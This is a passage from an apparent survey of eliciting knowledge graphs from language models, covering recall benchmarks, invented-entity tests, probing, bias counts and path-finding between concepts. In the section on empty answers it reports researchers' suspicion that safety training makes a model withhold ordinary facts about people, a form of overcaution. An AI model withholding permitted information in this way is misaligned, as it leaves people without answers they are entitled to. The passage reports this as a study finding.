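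In the same test, the much smaller GPT-5-nano had a precision of 86.5%, slightly higher than GPT-5.1's. But it gave a median of 8 triples per entity, compared with 47 for GPT-5.1. A model can get high precision by listing only the facts it is most likely to get right, so precision needs to be read together with recall.

### BeQu: measuring what is missing

Measuring recall requires a list of facts that the model could have stated. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski built such lists for 10,000 entities and called the benchmark BeQu. They picked the entities at random from Wikipedia, leaving out short articles and ambiguous names. For each one, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Llama 4 Scout then extracted about 110 reference triples per entity from the article and from search snippets of the pages.

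The model under test gets GPTKB's prompt and lists all the facts it can. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, then judges in two directions:

- **Precision.** Gemma sees one triple from the tested model and the ten most relevant passages from the collected documents. It decides whether the passages entail the triple, meaning that the triple follows from them, or contradict it, or do neither.
- **Recall.** Gemma sees one reference triple and everything the tested model wrote about the entity. It decides whether the reference triple follows from that.

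Only entailed triples count as successes. The main comparison covered 20 models and 500 of the entities, with 1,000 sampled triples in each direction and five runs per model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 35% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 26% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 25% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55% | 25% | 34% |
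| Grok 4.3 | 89% | 14% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 93% | 9% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28% | 6% | 9% |

None of the 20 models had a recall above 35%. GPT-5 Nano was the most precise, but its answers covered less than a tenth of the reference triples. Larger open-weight models generally did better, though Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion weights, had a lower F1 than Gemma 3 with 12 billion.

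Most of the missing recall comes from facts that were absent from the models' answers. GPT-5.4's answers entailed 26.4% of the reference triples and contradicted 3.7%. The other 69.9% were neither entailed nor contradicted.

The recall figures are rough, with errors in both directions. Twenty web pages contain only about 41% of the information in 200, so a fuller reference list would probably make every model look less complete. But the list also contains a lot of noise, which can make models look less complete than they are, because they are marked down for not reproducing off-topic snippets. When Giordano and Razniewski applied the precision test to the reference triples, about 91% of those from Wikipedia passed, but only 56% of those from web snippets did.

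Gemma can also be too strict. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its length and connections, but got no credit for the reference triple that it is a branch line. In a check of 100 verdicts of each type, people agreed with 84% of Gemma's precision verdicts and 75% of its recall verdicts. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because every model had the same judge and reference list.

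BeQu's random entities also all have a Wikipedia article, whereas a crawl reaches many that don't. Hu and colleagues estimate that 36.8% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are missing even from Wikidata, which has much looser criteria for inclusion. They confirmed through web searches that 90.5% of these missing entities exist, but found no support for others, such as "God and Fatherland" as the official English motto of the Colombian Air Force.

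### Empty answers and invented entities

In another test with 100 entities from each of ten domains, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout all did best on events and worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, twice as many as in any other domain. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model withhold facts about people. If so, the graph's gaps about people result more from withheld facts than from missing knowledge.

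A model should return an empty list for something that doesn't exist. To test this, Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 entities, from the believable Mediterranean Logistics Coordination Agency to the implausible Milan Flying Public Transport System.

| Model | Invented entities it described | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

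Llama 4 Scout accepted nearly every name but wrote only about seven triples for each. DeepSeek rejected more than half of the names but wrote about 45 triples for each one it accepted. In a crawl, writing so many triples per name could be worse than accepting more names, because every invented triple can introduce further names to ask about.

### What another prompt brings out

BeQu also shows how many facts models omit because of the prompt. Giordano and Razniewski had the same three models use relations from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things on web pages. When the prompt allowed only a fixed list of relations, GPT-5.4's precision rose from 71% to 84%, but its recall fell from about 25% to 12%. The model could state the omitted facts, since it had done so under the open prompt. Removing the fixed list but keeping the instruction to follow Schema.org recovered much of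 the recall.

GPT-5.4 kept to the list in 98 to 99% of its triples, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so in only 59% with the Schema.org list and 78% with a similar list from Wikidata.

They also tried a simplified version of LMCRAWL, which first requests relations and then the objects for each one. With GPT-5.4, its precision was only 52%, compared with 71% for the single GPTKB request. The original LMCRAWL had high precision with GPT-3. The simplified version kept the "Don't know" option but dropped the rule that two wordings must agree, and that rule may have accounted for much of the original's precision. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, had its best F1 with the simplified version, 20% compared with 11%.

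Suggesting larger numbers of triples in the prompt increased GPT-5.4's recall from 21% to 27%, after which its F1 levelled off. Its precision fell from 78% to between 71% and 73%.

The effect of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering, depends on the model. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference between low, medium and high effort was at most three points of F1. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was large:

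| Effort | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85.3% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Medium | 79.7% | 24.7% | 37.7% |
| High | 76.9% | 30.6% | 43.8% |

Opus returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at low effort but for only 15 at high effort, where its answers were also about twice as long. The weights were the same, so a crawl at low effort would have missed many facts that the model could state.

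Giordano and Razniewski conclude that reasoning has little effect on most models. But these tests compared different amounts of reasoning, and turning it off may have a larger effect. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4's precision was 84% at medium effort and 71% with reasoning off, while its recall was about a quarter both times. This is only weak evidence, because Giordano and Razniewski warn against comparing scores across these experiments, and DeepSeek V3.2 showed no such difference.

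Successive models from one developer differ in a similar way. On 200 entities, F1 was 42% for GPT-5.1, 23% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 was the most precise model in the series but had a recall of only 13.5%. It probably wrote down a smaller share of the facts it had stored, since OpenAI's model is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge in one version and regained it soon after.

### Claims that the evidence does not settle

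Saeed and Razniewski randomly sampled 1,000 of the encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini wrote for LLMpedia, split each into up to ten claims and compared these with Wikipedia. Wikipedia covered only 567 of the subjects. For those, GPT-4.1-nano classified 68.4% of the claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as unverifiable.

The mix changes greatly with distance from the seed:

| Hops from the seed | Subjects in Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
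|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

For the 433 subjects not in Wikipedia, they searched a selection of reputable websites and found usable evidence on 311. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims and refuted 0.6%.

In a second paper on the project, Saeed and Razniewski sum this up as "a model's dominant failure is silence, not error". The wording is misleading because GPT-5-mini wrote every one of these claims, and the information missing was in Wikipedia. BeQu better supports the idea that models omit facts more often than they get them wrong, because it tests whether known facts appear in the model's answers.

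The real error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to over 30%, even if the judge made no mistakes. The judge marked 1.2% of the claims as refuted, but it could do so only when the evidence contradicted a claim. If a model makes up the year a village school opened, few sources will mention the school, so the claim counts as unverifiable.

Many unverifiable claims are probably true. For an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and did not settle the other six. The selected websites supported five of those six. But the conference is well documented, and the share of true claims may be much lower for obscure subjects.

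A human check of 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, confirmed 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 82% of the "refuted" ones and 94% of the "unverifiable" ones. The judge therefore seems accurate enough to show the overall pattern.

The decline with depth differs from the steady accuracy that Ghosh and colleagues found in GPT-4.1's triples. The difference may be partly due to the evidence used to check the facts. Wikipedia has less information on more obscure subjects, whereas Ghosh and colleagues searched the whole web for each triple. Writing an encyclopedia article also requires a model to fill several sections, which may produce more doubtful details than listing a few facts.

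### Facts a model holds but does not write

A model may have information about a fact that never appears in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They used versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion weights.

They did not judge knowledge by a single answer. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and gave every distinct answer a score. Their measure of knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

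K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it generates an answer or the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They can also come from a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions to separate correct from incorrect answers.

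One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
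| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by how likely Gemma is to write them, "Volvo" is above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" is above none, so the correct answer ranks higher in 3/8 of the pairs. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

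The probe gave a higher K than any of the output scores for every model and relation. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never written it. This falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model's probability of writing the answer was also below 1%.

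Luck can't easily explain a consistent gap across all three models and all four relations, though it could explain a few of these cases. If there is one correct answer and only four incorrect ones, random scores rank the correct one first a fifth of the time.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found something similar with fewer samples. They sampled 30 answers to each question from Mistral 7B and used a probe to choose one. On trivia questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, the chosen answers were up to 30 or 40 percentage points more accurate than ordinary answers. But a probe trained on one dataset rarely did better on another than a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities, unless the two datasets required similar skills. The probes may therefore detect something narrower than truth in general.

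It is also debatable whether this counts as holding a fact. The probe shows that the model can recognize a correct answer once somebody supplies it, much as many people can't recall an actor's name but recognize it immediately in a list. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models because of the cost, so the gap may be quite different in the models behind the big graphs.

Merging even a thousand runs of the crawl would not add a fact that the model almost never writes as a triple.

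### Is the graph a lower bound?

Researchers often call an elicited graph a lower bound on what the model holds, because a crawl requests facts about each entity only once, with one prompt, and stops before it has reached everything. But it is a lower bound only if the model holds every triple in the graph and the graph counts each triple once.

False triples violate the first condition. If 75% of the 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 are true, the graph contains about 75 million true statements. Some of those may be lucky guesses. Even if a certain Giovanni Rossi never appeared in a model's training data, the model can guess from his name that he is Italian and usually be right.

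The second does not hold because the graph contains duplicates, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these make the graph overestimate the model's knowledge. Their estimate of at least 2% counts only names that GPT-4.1 had listed in a triple as aliases of other entities, so the true share is probably much higher. In GPTKB 2.0, counting names instead of entities would have overstated the total by 45%, even though different entities that share a name lower that count.

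The total is safest to treat as a lower bound on what the model states, because GPT-4.1 wrote all of those triples, including the false ones, apart from changes made by the clean-up software. To use it as a lower bound on true facts, one must first correct it for errors and duplicates. Even then, it doesn't show how much more there is to find. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 again for 100 missing spouse triples, it gave the right answer for only 9%, so asking again leaves many gaps unfilled.

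### Counting women, men and Americans

Incomplete graphs can also mislead about a model's biases. GPTKB v1.5 has 196,000 triples that give someone's gender as female and 168,000 that give it as male, while GPTKB 2.0 has 34,000 female and 70,000 male. Someone who had only one of these graphs might conclude that OpenAI's models favour whichever gender is more common in it.

The two models may really differ, but the counts can't establish this because they depend on how often a model outputs a person's gender. Suppose a graph has 600 men and 400 women, and the model outputs a gender triple for 15% of the men and 30% of the women. The graph then has 90 male and 120 female triples, although most of the people in it are men.

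Something like this probably happened in GPTKB v1.5, which gives no gender for most of its people. Among politicians with a stated gender, women outnumber men by about three to one, which is far from the real proportion. Ghosh and colleagues see the high share of women as a sign that OpenAI actively reduced gender bias in training. It could also mean that GPT-4.1 tends to mention gender when it is unusual for a profession. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because women outnumber men by about 40 to one among the graph's nurses.

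The ratio of women to men in the graph depends on which class is counted. There are 1.31 women for every man among entities labeled "person", but 0.88 among those labeled "human".

The graph's apparent political lean mostly disappears when facts are counted per party member. The graph has 11,781 triples recording membership of the US Democratic Party and 9,452 for the Republican Party, but the two parties have almost the same number of positive facts, such as awards, per member (0.359 and 0.361). Negative facts, such as convictions, are rare for both and slightly more frequent for Republicans.

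The lean towards the United States is more robust, since it appears in both graphs. In GPTKB v1.5, 31.5% of the stated nationalities are American and about 1% are Chinese, although the United States has 4.3% of the world's population and China has 17.6%. GPTKB 2.0 has about 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China. However, both crawls used English prompts, and in the small crawls about Babylon the prompt language changed the results more than any other setting. A crawl in Chinese might find far more about China in the same models.

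## Connecting two concepts by a path of bounded length

To find out how waste relates to environmental protection, one can look for a path between the two concepts. Given a starting concept *a*, a target concept *b* and a maximum length *k*, a solution is any path from *a* to *b* with at most *k* hops. The person asking doesn't know which nodes lie in between, and often doesn't know whether there are any.

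*ConRAG* (2026) defines nearly the same task, but with chains drawn from documents instead of a model's weights. The answer has two parts, the chain and a prose explanation. Keeping them separate lets a reader check each link without searching for it in a paragraph. This is just as useful when the links come from a model.

Many systems also let a path follow an arrow backwards. The graph of six facts at the start had no path from whale to shark, because both arrows end at ocean. Reading the second arrow in reverse gives a two-hop path, in which a whale lives in the ocean and the ocean is home to the shark. This adds many connections, but most are weak, since any two things that share a property are now connected.

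### Searching from one end or from both

The simplest method is the breadth-first search that a crawl uses. The software starts from whale and collects nodes hop by hop until it finds lungs or reaches the length limit.

A search from both ends also works backwards from the target. It collects everything with an arrow to lungs, which includes mammal, and stops when the two collections share a node. If every node has *n* links in each direction, a search from one end examines about *n*ᵏ nodes, and a search from both ends about 2*n*^(k/2). With 10 links per node and a path of four hops, that is 10,000 nodes compared with 200.

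Both methods need a finished graph. The large elicited graphs mostly cover named entities, so for everyday concepts the software usually has to get the triples from a model during the search. Working backwards then becomes harder, because while "What does a mammal have?" is a manageable question, "What has lungs?" has thousands of correct answers and the model will list only a few.

A model can also steer the search. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), a model must follow links from one Wikipedia page to another. At each step it is given the current page's title, the target, its route so far and a list of links, and it picks a link from the list. With Llama 3 70B, the share of completed games fell steadily as the shortest possible route got longer. The software makes the game easier by listing, for many pages, only the 50 links closest to the target.

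### How far a few hops reach

In GPTKB 2.0, the graph that Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-5.1, an entity has an average of 15.8 links to other entities. If no two links led to the same entity, three hops would reach 15.8³, or about 3,900 entities, and five hops would reach about 985,000 of the graph's 1.6 million.

The average of 15.8 covers only the roughly one million entities that the software queried the model about. The others have no outgoing links, so the average over all entities is 9.9. The table shows both averages.

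| Hops | Nodes reached with 15.8 links each | Nodes reached with 9.9 links each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 250 | 98 |
| 3 | 3,900 | 970 |
| 4 | 62,000 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 985,000 | 95,000 |
| 6 | more than the whole graph | 941,000 |

The lower average delays the explosive growth by only about one hop. The real numbers in both columns are smaller because many links lead to the same entities. While the crawl explored its first 500,000 entities, the software matched an object to an existing entity about four times as often as it created a new one.

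These figures give a rough idea of how strong a path is as evidence. If all links pointed to random entities, with 15.8 links each, the 3,900 three-hop chains from one entity would have about a 1 in 400 chance of reaching a given target. At six hops there would be about ten chains to every target, so finding one would give no information about the two entities.

Real links are far from random. Hu and colleagues report that 55.6% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 occur only once, and 83.6% occur fewer than five times. If they counted how often each entity appears as an object, the remaining 16% must receive more than 80% of all links. These are hubs such as the United States, and nearly everything has a short path to them. A two-hop path to a little-known village is therefore much more informative than one to the United States.

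### How errors multiply

A path is correct only if every triple in it is correct. If each triple is independently correct with probability *p*, a path of *k* hops is correct with probability *p*ᵏ. The table sets *p* to the 75% precision that Ghosh and colleagues found for the GPT-4.1 graph and to the two human estimates for GPTKB 2.0, 90% and 94.5%.

| Hops | 75% of triples true | 90% | 94.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
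| 1 | 75% | 90% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 56% | 81% | 89% |
| 3 | 42% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 24% | 59% | 75% |

At 75% precision, more than half of all three-hop paths contain at least one false triple. A modest difference in the precision of single triples therefore matters a lot for paths.

The triples in a path are not independent. When a model invents an entity, everything it writes about that entity is false, so the errors cluster and more paths are free of them than the table suggests. But the search can also favor paths with errors. Two unrelated concepts have few true connections, so any short path the search finds between them is more likely than average to contain a false triple or a node that merges two things with the same name.

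Finding several paths makes it more likely that at least one is correct. With three separate three-hop paths, each with a 42% chance of being correct, the likelihood rises to about 81%. This calculation holds only if the paths share no triples, and paths that run through the same hub often share some.

### CO-NNECT: joining two models

People leave a lot unsaid when they argue. Someone who writes that a car was too old and that its engine broke down expects the reader to know that cars have engines. Becker, Korfhage and colleagues (2021), in *CO-NNECT*, tried to recover this missing knowledge by finding paths of up to three hops between concepts in neighbouring sentences. For "Berliners produce too much waste" and a sentence about environmental protection, the path is

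waste → receives action → recycle → part of → environmental protection

CO-NNECT combines two models, both trained further on ConceptNet. The first, COREC-LM, is a relation classifier based on DistilBERT. It takes two concepts, such as car and engine, and predicts which of 13 relations hold between them, if any. Becker and colleagues added pairs of unrelated concepts to its training data to teach it to recognize them. It accepts a relation only if its confidence is at least 0.9.

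The second model, COMET, is based on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It takes one concept and a relation and generates the other concept, so from "waste" and "receives action" it might produce "recycle". COMET's first answer was the expected one for 23.5% of ConceptNet test triples, and the expected answer was among its first ten for 65.9%. These figures understate the quality of COMET's answers, because a question like "what is an oven used for?" has many good answers and the test accepts only one.

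To build a longer path from *a* to *b*, the software repeats these steps:

1. It combines the current concept with each of the 13 relations and their 13 inverses, and has COMET generate the ten most likely concepts for each. This gives up to 260 candidates.
2. It compares each candidate with the target, using embeddings, and keeps only those with a similarity of at least 0.7.
3. If a candidate's similarity to the target is above 0.95, the software treats the two as the same concept and the path is complete.
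4. Otherwise the candidate becomes the next starting point, up to a limit of three hops.

Without the filter in step 2, the third hop could produce more than 17 million candidates. Another filter discards paths in which a relation connects the wrong parts of speech, such as "is a" connecting two verbs instead of two nouns. The software then runs the search again from *b* towards *a*. Each run has to reach the other concept by itself, whereas in the search from both ends described above, the two runs meet in the middle.

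Finally, the software merges the results. If COREC-LM found a direct relation between two concepts, the software discards any longer path between them. If only COMET found a connection, the software keeps COMET's path, and if neither found one, the software treats the concepts as unconnected.

The similarity filter keeps the search manageable, but it can discard useful intermediate concepts that don't resemble the target. For example, "mammal" links "whale" to "lungs", but it is probably not very similar to "lungs", so the search might drop it after the first hop.

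### How people judged the paths

Becker and colleagues compared both models with an older method that retrieves paths of up to three hops from ConceptNet itself. This method looks for the shortest paths between two concepts and ranks them by how central their nodes are in the surrounding graph. They ran the comparison on two collections of arguments, IKAT and ARC, in which people had written down the unstated knowledge.

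For 100 sentence pairs from each collection, two annotators judged whether each path was a relevant explanation of the connection. A third person settled their disagreements.

| | COREC-LM | COMET | ConceptNet paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKAT: concept pairs connected | 21,934 | 3,660 | 50,003 |
| IKAT: average hops | 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| IKAT: relevant or very relevant | 89% | 77% | 58% |
| IKAT: irrelevant or misleading | 3% | 5% | 15% |
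| ARC: relevant or very relevant | 88% | 77% | 58% |
| ARC: irrelevant or misleading | 4% | 14% | 13% |

ConceptNet connected most of the roughly 60,000 concept pairs from IKAT, although these were all the combinations of a concept from one sentence with a concept from the other. This fits the reach calculation above, since having a path of three hops or fewer doesn't set a pair apart if nearly every pair has one. About 71% of the relations in these paths were "related to", which conveys little information. One path used it to link Facebook to book and then book to data. When Becker and colleagues used COREC-LM to replace the vague relations with more specific ones where possible, the share of relevant paths rose from 58% to 64% for IKAT and 66% for ARC.

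The results are good for direct relations but much weaker for longer paths. For IKAT, COMET added only about 2,100 connections to COREC-LM's 21,934. Of COMET's own paths, 69% had one hop, so COMET's 77% mostly reflects single triples.

Becker and colleagues also looked at cases where COREC-LM had found a direct relation between two concepts and COMET a longer path. The annotators preferred the direct relation in 90% of these cases. All the longer paths from IKAT contained an irrelevant or uninformative node, and half contained a misleading one, though 30% also included a concept that mattered for the explanation and was missing from the direct relation. There were only ten such cases per collection. These cases also least needed a longer path, so they don't show how good COMET's paths are when no direct relation exists.

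Becker and colleagues also compared the paths automatically with the knowledge that people had written down, but these scores are hard to interpret because a path can be a good explanation without resembling the one sentence that a person wrote. On one measure for ARC, the ConceptNet paths with replaced relations scored higher than CO-NNECT, contrary to the annotators' judgments.

### Generating a whole path at once

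CO-NNECT builds its longer paths one hop at a time, so a bad first hop can ruin the rest of the path. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, instead trained GPT-2 to write the whole path. They trained it on about 2.8 million random walks of one to three hops through ConceptNet, leaving out vague relations such as "related to" and requiring all the relations in a walk to be different.

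In the training text, the target comes first, then a separator, then the path from the starting concept to the target. GPT-2 writes from left to right, so without this arrangement it would have to choose its first hop before knowing where the path should end. After training, it gets a target and a starting concept and writes the rest. To connect magazine with bookstore, it produced

magazine → is a → book → at location → bookstore

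The first triple is not literally true, but the path does help to answer a question about where to find magazines.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model with the same design but random initial weights, so that it learned only from the ConceptNet walks. Comparing the two models gives an idea of what GPT-2's pretraining contributed. The table shows results for questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. People rated 50 paths from each model on a five-point scale, and Wang and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages.

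| | GPT-2 | Random initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that reach the target | 97.3% | 91.2% |
| Paths with a triple that ConceptNet lacks | 75.8% | 58.2% |
| Average validity rating | 89.2% | 60.1% |
| Average relevance rating | 87.5% | 70.5% |

The large difference in validity suggests that much of the paths' quality comes from knowledge stored in GPT-2's weights. The model with random weights produced, for example, the statement that committing perjury causes people to make peace. When Wang and colleagues combined GPT-2's paths with ConceptNet's, the accuracy of a RoBERTa-based question-answering system on CommonsenseQA rose from 68.7% to 72.7%.

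The system generates a path from the question to every answer option, including the wrong ones, and reaches the target 97% of the time. COREC-LM can classify two concepts as unrelated, but this generator cannot, so the paths it produces are not evidence that the concepts are connected.

When the paths already exist, software can select one relation at a time or compare complete paths. *HiddenPathQA* favours the second approach for graphs supplied to a model. It shows the model all the candidate chains of relations that start at a given entity and has it choose one, so an early mistake can't eliminate the right chain. This is practical only for short paths or sparse graphs. With 15.8 links per node, there could be 3,900 three-hop paths from a single entity.

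### One bridge is often enough

Kumar and Schockaert (2023), in *Solving Hard Analogy Questions with Relation Embedding Chains*, limited their paths to two hops. They found that longer ConceptNet paths were often too noisy to be useful and that one intermediate concept was usually enough. In their example, "rain" alone connects "umbrella" and "cloudy", because an umbrella protects against rain and rain requires clouds.

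Their edges carry relation embeddings instead of labels such as "used for". The embeddings come from RelBERT, a version of RoBERTa trained to represent how two words are related. Because RelBERT returns an embedding even for unrelated pairs, Kumar and Schockaert trained a classifier to estimate whether an embedding expresses a clear relationship. They had GPT-4 write about 11,000 related pairs and scrambled these to get unrelated ones. The classifier scores horse and pony at 0.99, and farmer and slicker at 0.10.

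The classifier also helps find bridges that ConceptNet lacks. For each of the two concepts, the software takes about 500 words with similar meanings and adds a link wherever the classifier's score is above 0.75. With ConceptNet alone, the software finds "flattery" and "persuade" between "blandishment" and "coax". When it uses the extra links and also accepts links through near-synonyms, it finds "enticement", "seduction", "wooing" and others.

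They tested the chains on analogy questions, such as which pair of words is related the same way as "reprehensible" and "condemn". RelBERT alone chose "depraved" and "admire". The chains gave the right answer, "estimable" and "praise", because reprehensible things are condemnable and estimable things are praiseworthy.

Comparing chains raised average accuracy from 31% to 44.5% on the questions where RelBERT's embeddings were least informative, but lowered it from 71% to 61% on those where they were most informative. As with CO-NNECT, an indirect path helps when there is no clear direct relation and tends to hurt when there is one. GPT-4 scored higher than the chains on both groups, with 59.5% and 73%, though some of the questions may have been in its training data.

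The embeddings carry information that ordinary labels lose. When only ConceptNet paths were used, accuracy on questions from US college entrance tests was 40% with ConceptNet's own labels and 57% with embeddings. But each embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that nobody can read, and readability is one of the main attractions of a graph.

### Asking current models for paths

Newer models can write paths without special training. In *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026), models must produce as many good connections as possible from memory. One of the 931 questions is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected with someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A possible answer is that Vettel and Max Verstappen both drove for Toro Rosso, and that Verstappen is Piquet's partner.

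Each path has to hold together, so that every triple begins where the previous one ended, and each triple has to be true. The score for a whole set of paths rewards quality and variety:

s = Σᵢ γ^(i−1) · f(uᵢ) · dᵢ

Here f(uᵢ) is the quality of the path in position *i*, and dᵢ is its distance from the most similar path already counted. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later paths count slightly less. A second path through another Toro Rosso driver would add almost nothing, because it repeats the same idea.

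Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than weaker ones, but no single model found most of the strong paths. More reasoning did not always help. A graph elicited from even a strong model is therefore missing some connections, much as the model's list of facts about one entity is incomplete.

Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* that every question in CREATE has at least one known connection, so a model never has to decide whether two things are related. Their test, KOMBINE, uses random pairs with no known relationship and now covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The 75 people tested scored below nearly every model. Connecting two things by a path was easier for models than drawing an analogy between them, while people found analogies easier.

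### Scoring a path

A search may return hundreds of paths, so the software needs a way to rank them. A model that writes paths already provides one score, the likelihood of the text, which is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each word given the words before it. This score favours short paths and familiar phrases. As with single triples, a common misconception can score very well.

Another option is to score each triple and combine the scores, but an average can make a path look acceptable when one of its triples is probably false. If a path has three triples that are true with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63. The product, 0.08, is the chance that the whole path is correct if the errors are independent. Wang and colleagues used an average when they had a separate model check the triples that ConceptNet lacked, so one very bad triple could go almost unnoticed.

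Wadhwa and colleagues give a path a score of zero if any of its triples is false. Otherwise, its score is the lowest specificity of any triple in it. The specificity of (e₁, r, e₂) depends on how many things could replace e₁ or how many could replace e₂ and leave the triple true, whichever number is larger. A language model estimates this number and converts it to a score from 1 to 5, with more replacements giving a lower score. Dakota Johnson therefore has a stronger connection with Antonio Banderas, her former stepfather, than with her many co-stars, and sharing a nationality is a very weak connection.

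This penalizes hubs, since a path through the United States nearly always includes a triple that is true of millions of people. But it is better suited to finding interesting connections than explanations. The path from whale to mammal to lungs explains the connection perfectly because it goes through a general class, yet it would get a low score because thousands of species are mammals and even more have lungs.

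### What people find natural

The early evidence on path quality comes from Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019), in *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*. They showed people two ConceptNet paths at a time and asked which was more natural, without defining the word. They collected about 90,000 such judgments and trained a neural network to give each path a score *m*. If two paths have scores m₁ and m₂, the predicted chance that somebody prefers the first is

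e^(m₁) / (e^(m₁) + e^(m₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

The 16 people who judged the same 59 pairs only partly agreed, so even always choosing the majority's favourite would have matched only 70.1% of their individual answers. No method could do better on those pairs, so the results below are closer to the highest possible score than they look. These results are for paths between common English words.

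| Method | Judgments predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 67.9% |
| Similarity of neighbouring words | 57.5% |
| Shorter path wins | 55.8% |
| Similarity of the two end words | 52.3% |
| Fewer branches along the path | 46.8% |

The last method, a form of hub penalty, did worse than chance. However, the two paths in a comparison usually had different endpoints, so a hub penalty may still help a search, which has to choose among several paths between the same two concepts.

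Choosing paths by word similarity also led to paths through hubs, because very common words are similar to almost everything in an embedding. For example, this method favored the path lead → run → very → poison, while the trained network favored lead → toxic → lethal → poison.

Natural paths are not always sound, though. One of the network's top paths between health and computer goes through disease and virus. The path reads smoothly because each half makes sense, but it depends on two meanings of "virus", the kind that causes disease and the kind found in a computer.

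Zhou and colleagues also tested whether natural paths are more coherent, using the types of relation in them. Some sequences of relations have a predictable result. If A is a B and B has C, then A normally has C, so whenever the graph also contains a direct link from A to C, that link should be "has". For each sequence of relations, they measured how much the direct links varied:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

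Here pⱼ is the share of direct links with relation *j*. If all of them are "has", H is zero. If four relations are equally common, H is about 1.4. The paths that the network rated most natural had the lowest average H, so the paths people find natural are, to some degree, those from which something follows.

### True at every step

In KOMBINE, Claude Opus 5 connected radio with the Milky Way in four hops:

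- (Radio, aired hit, "Vincent")
- ("Vincent", tribute to, Vincent van Gogh)
- (Vincent van Gogh, painted, *The Starry Night*)
- (*The Starry Night*, swirls depict, the Milky Way)

The last triple is debatable, but even if all four are true, we learn nothing about radio or the Milky Way from the path. Every step would still be true if we replaced radio with a jukebox, and we would learn nothing about jukeboxes either. Unlike the path from whale to lungs, this path supports no sensible new triple about its two ends.

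A much better connection is that the Milky Way gives off radio waves, which the engineer Karl Jansky detected in the early 1930s. A search for the shortest path might find this connection, but a search for the most surprising one probably wouldn't. Schapiro and colleagues were looking for original associations, so by their standards the path through van Gogh is a good answer. Whether a path is good therefore depends on its purpose, and a score developed for creativity is a poor guide to how well a path explains a connection.

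The evidence favours explaining a connection with a direct relation where one exists, and otherwise with a path of at most two or three hops that uses specific relations. A stricter test is to check whether the path supports a new triple linking its two ends, but this also rejects useful paths. For example, the path from umbrella to rain to cloudy explains how umbrella and cloudy are connected, even though no standard relation summarises the path.

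### Paths that leave English

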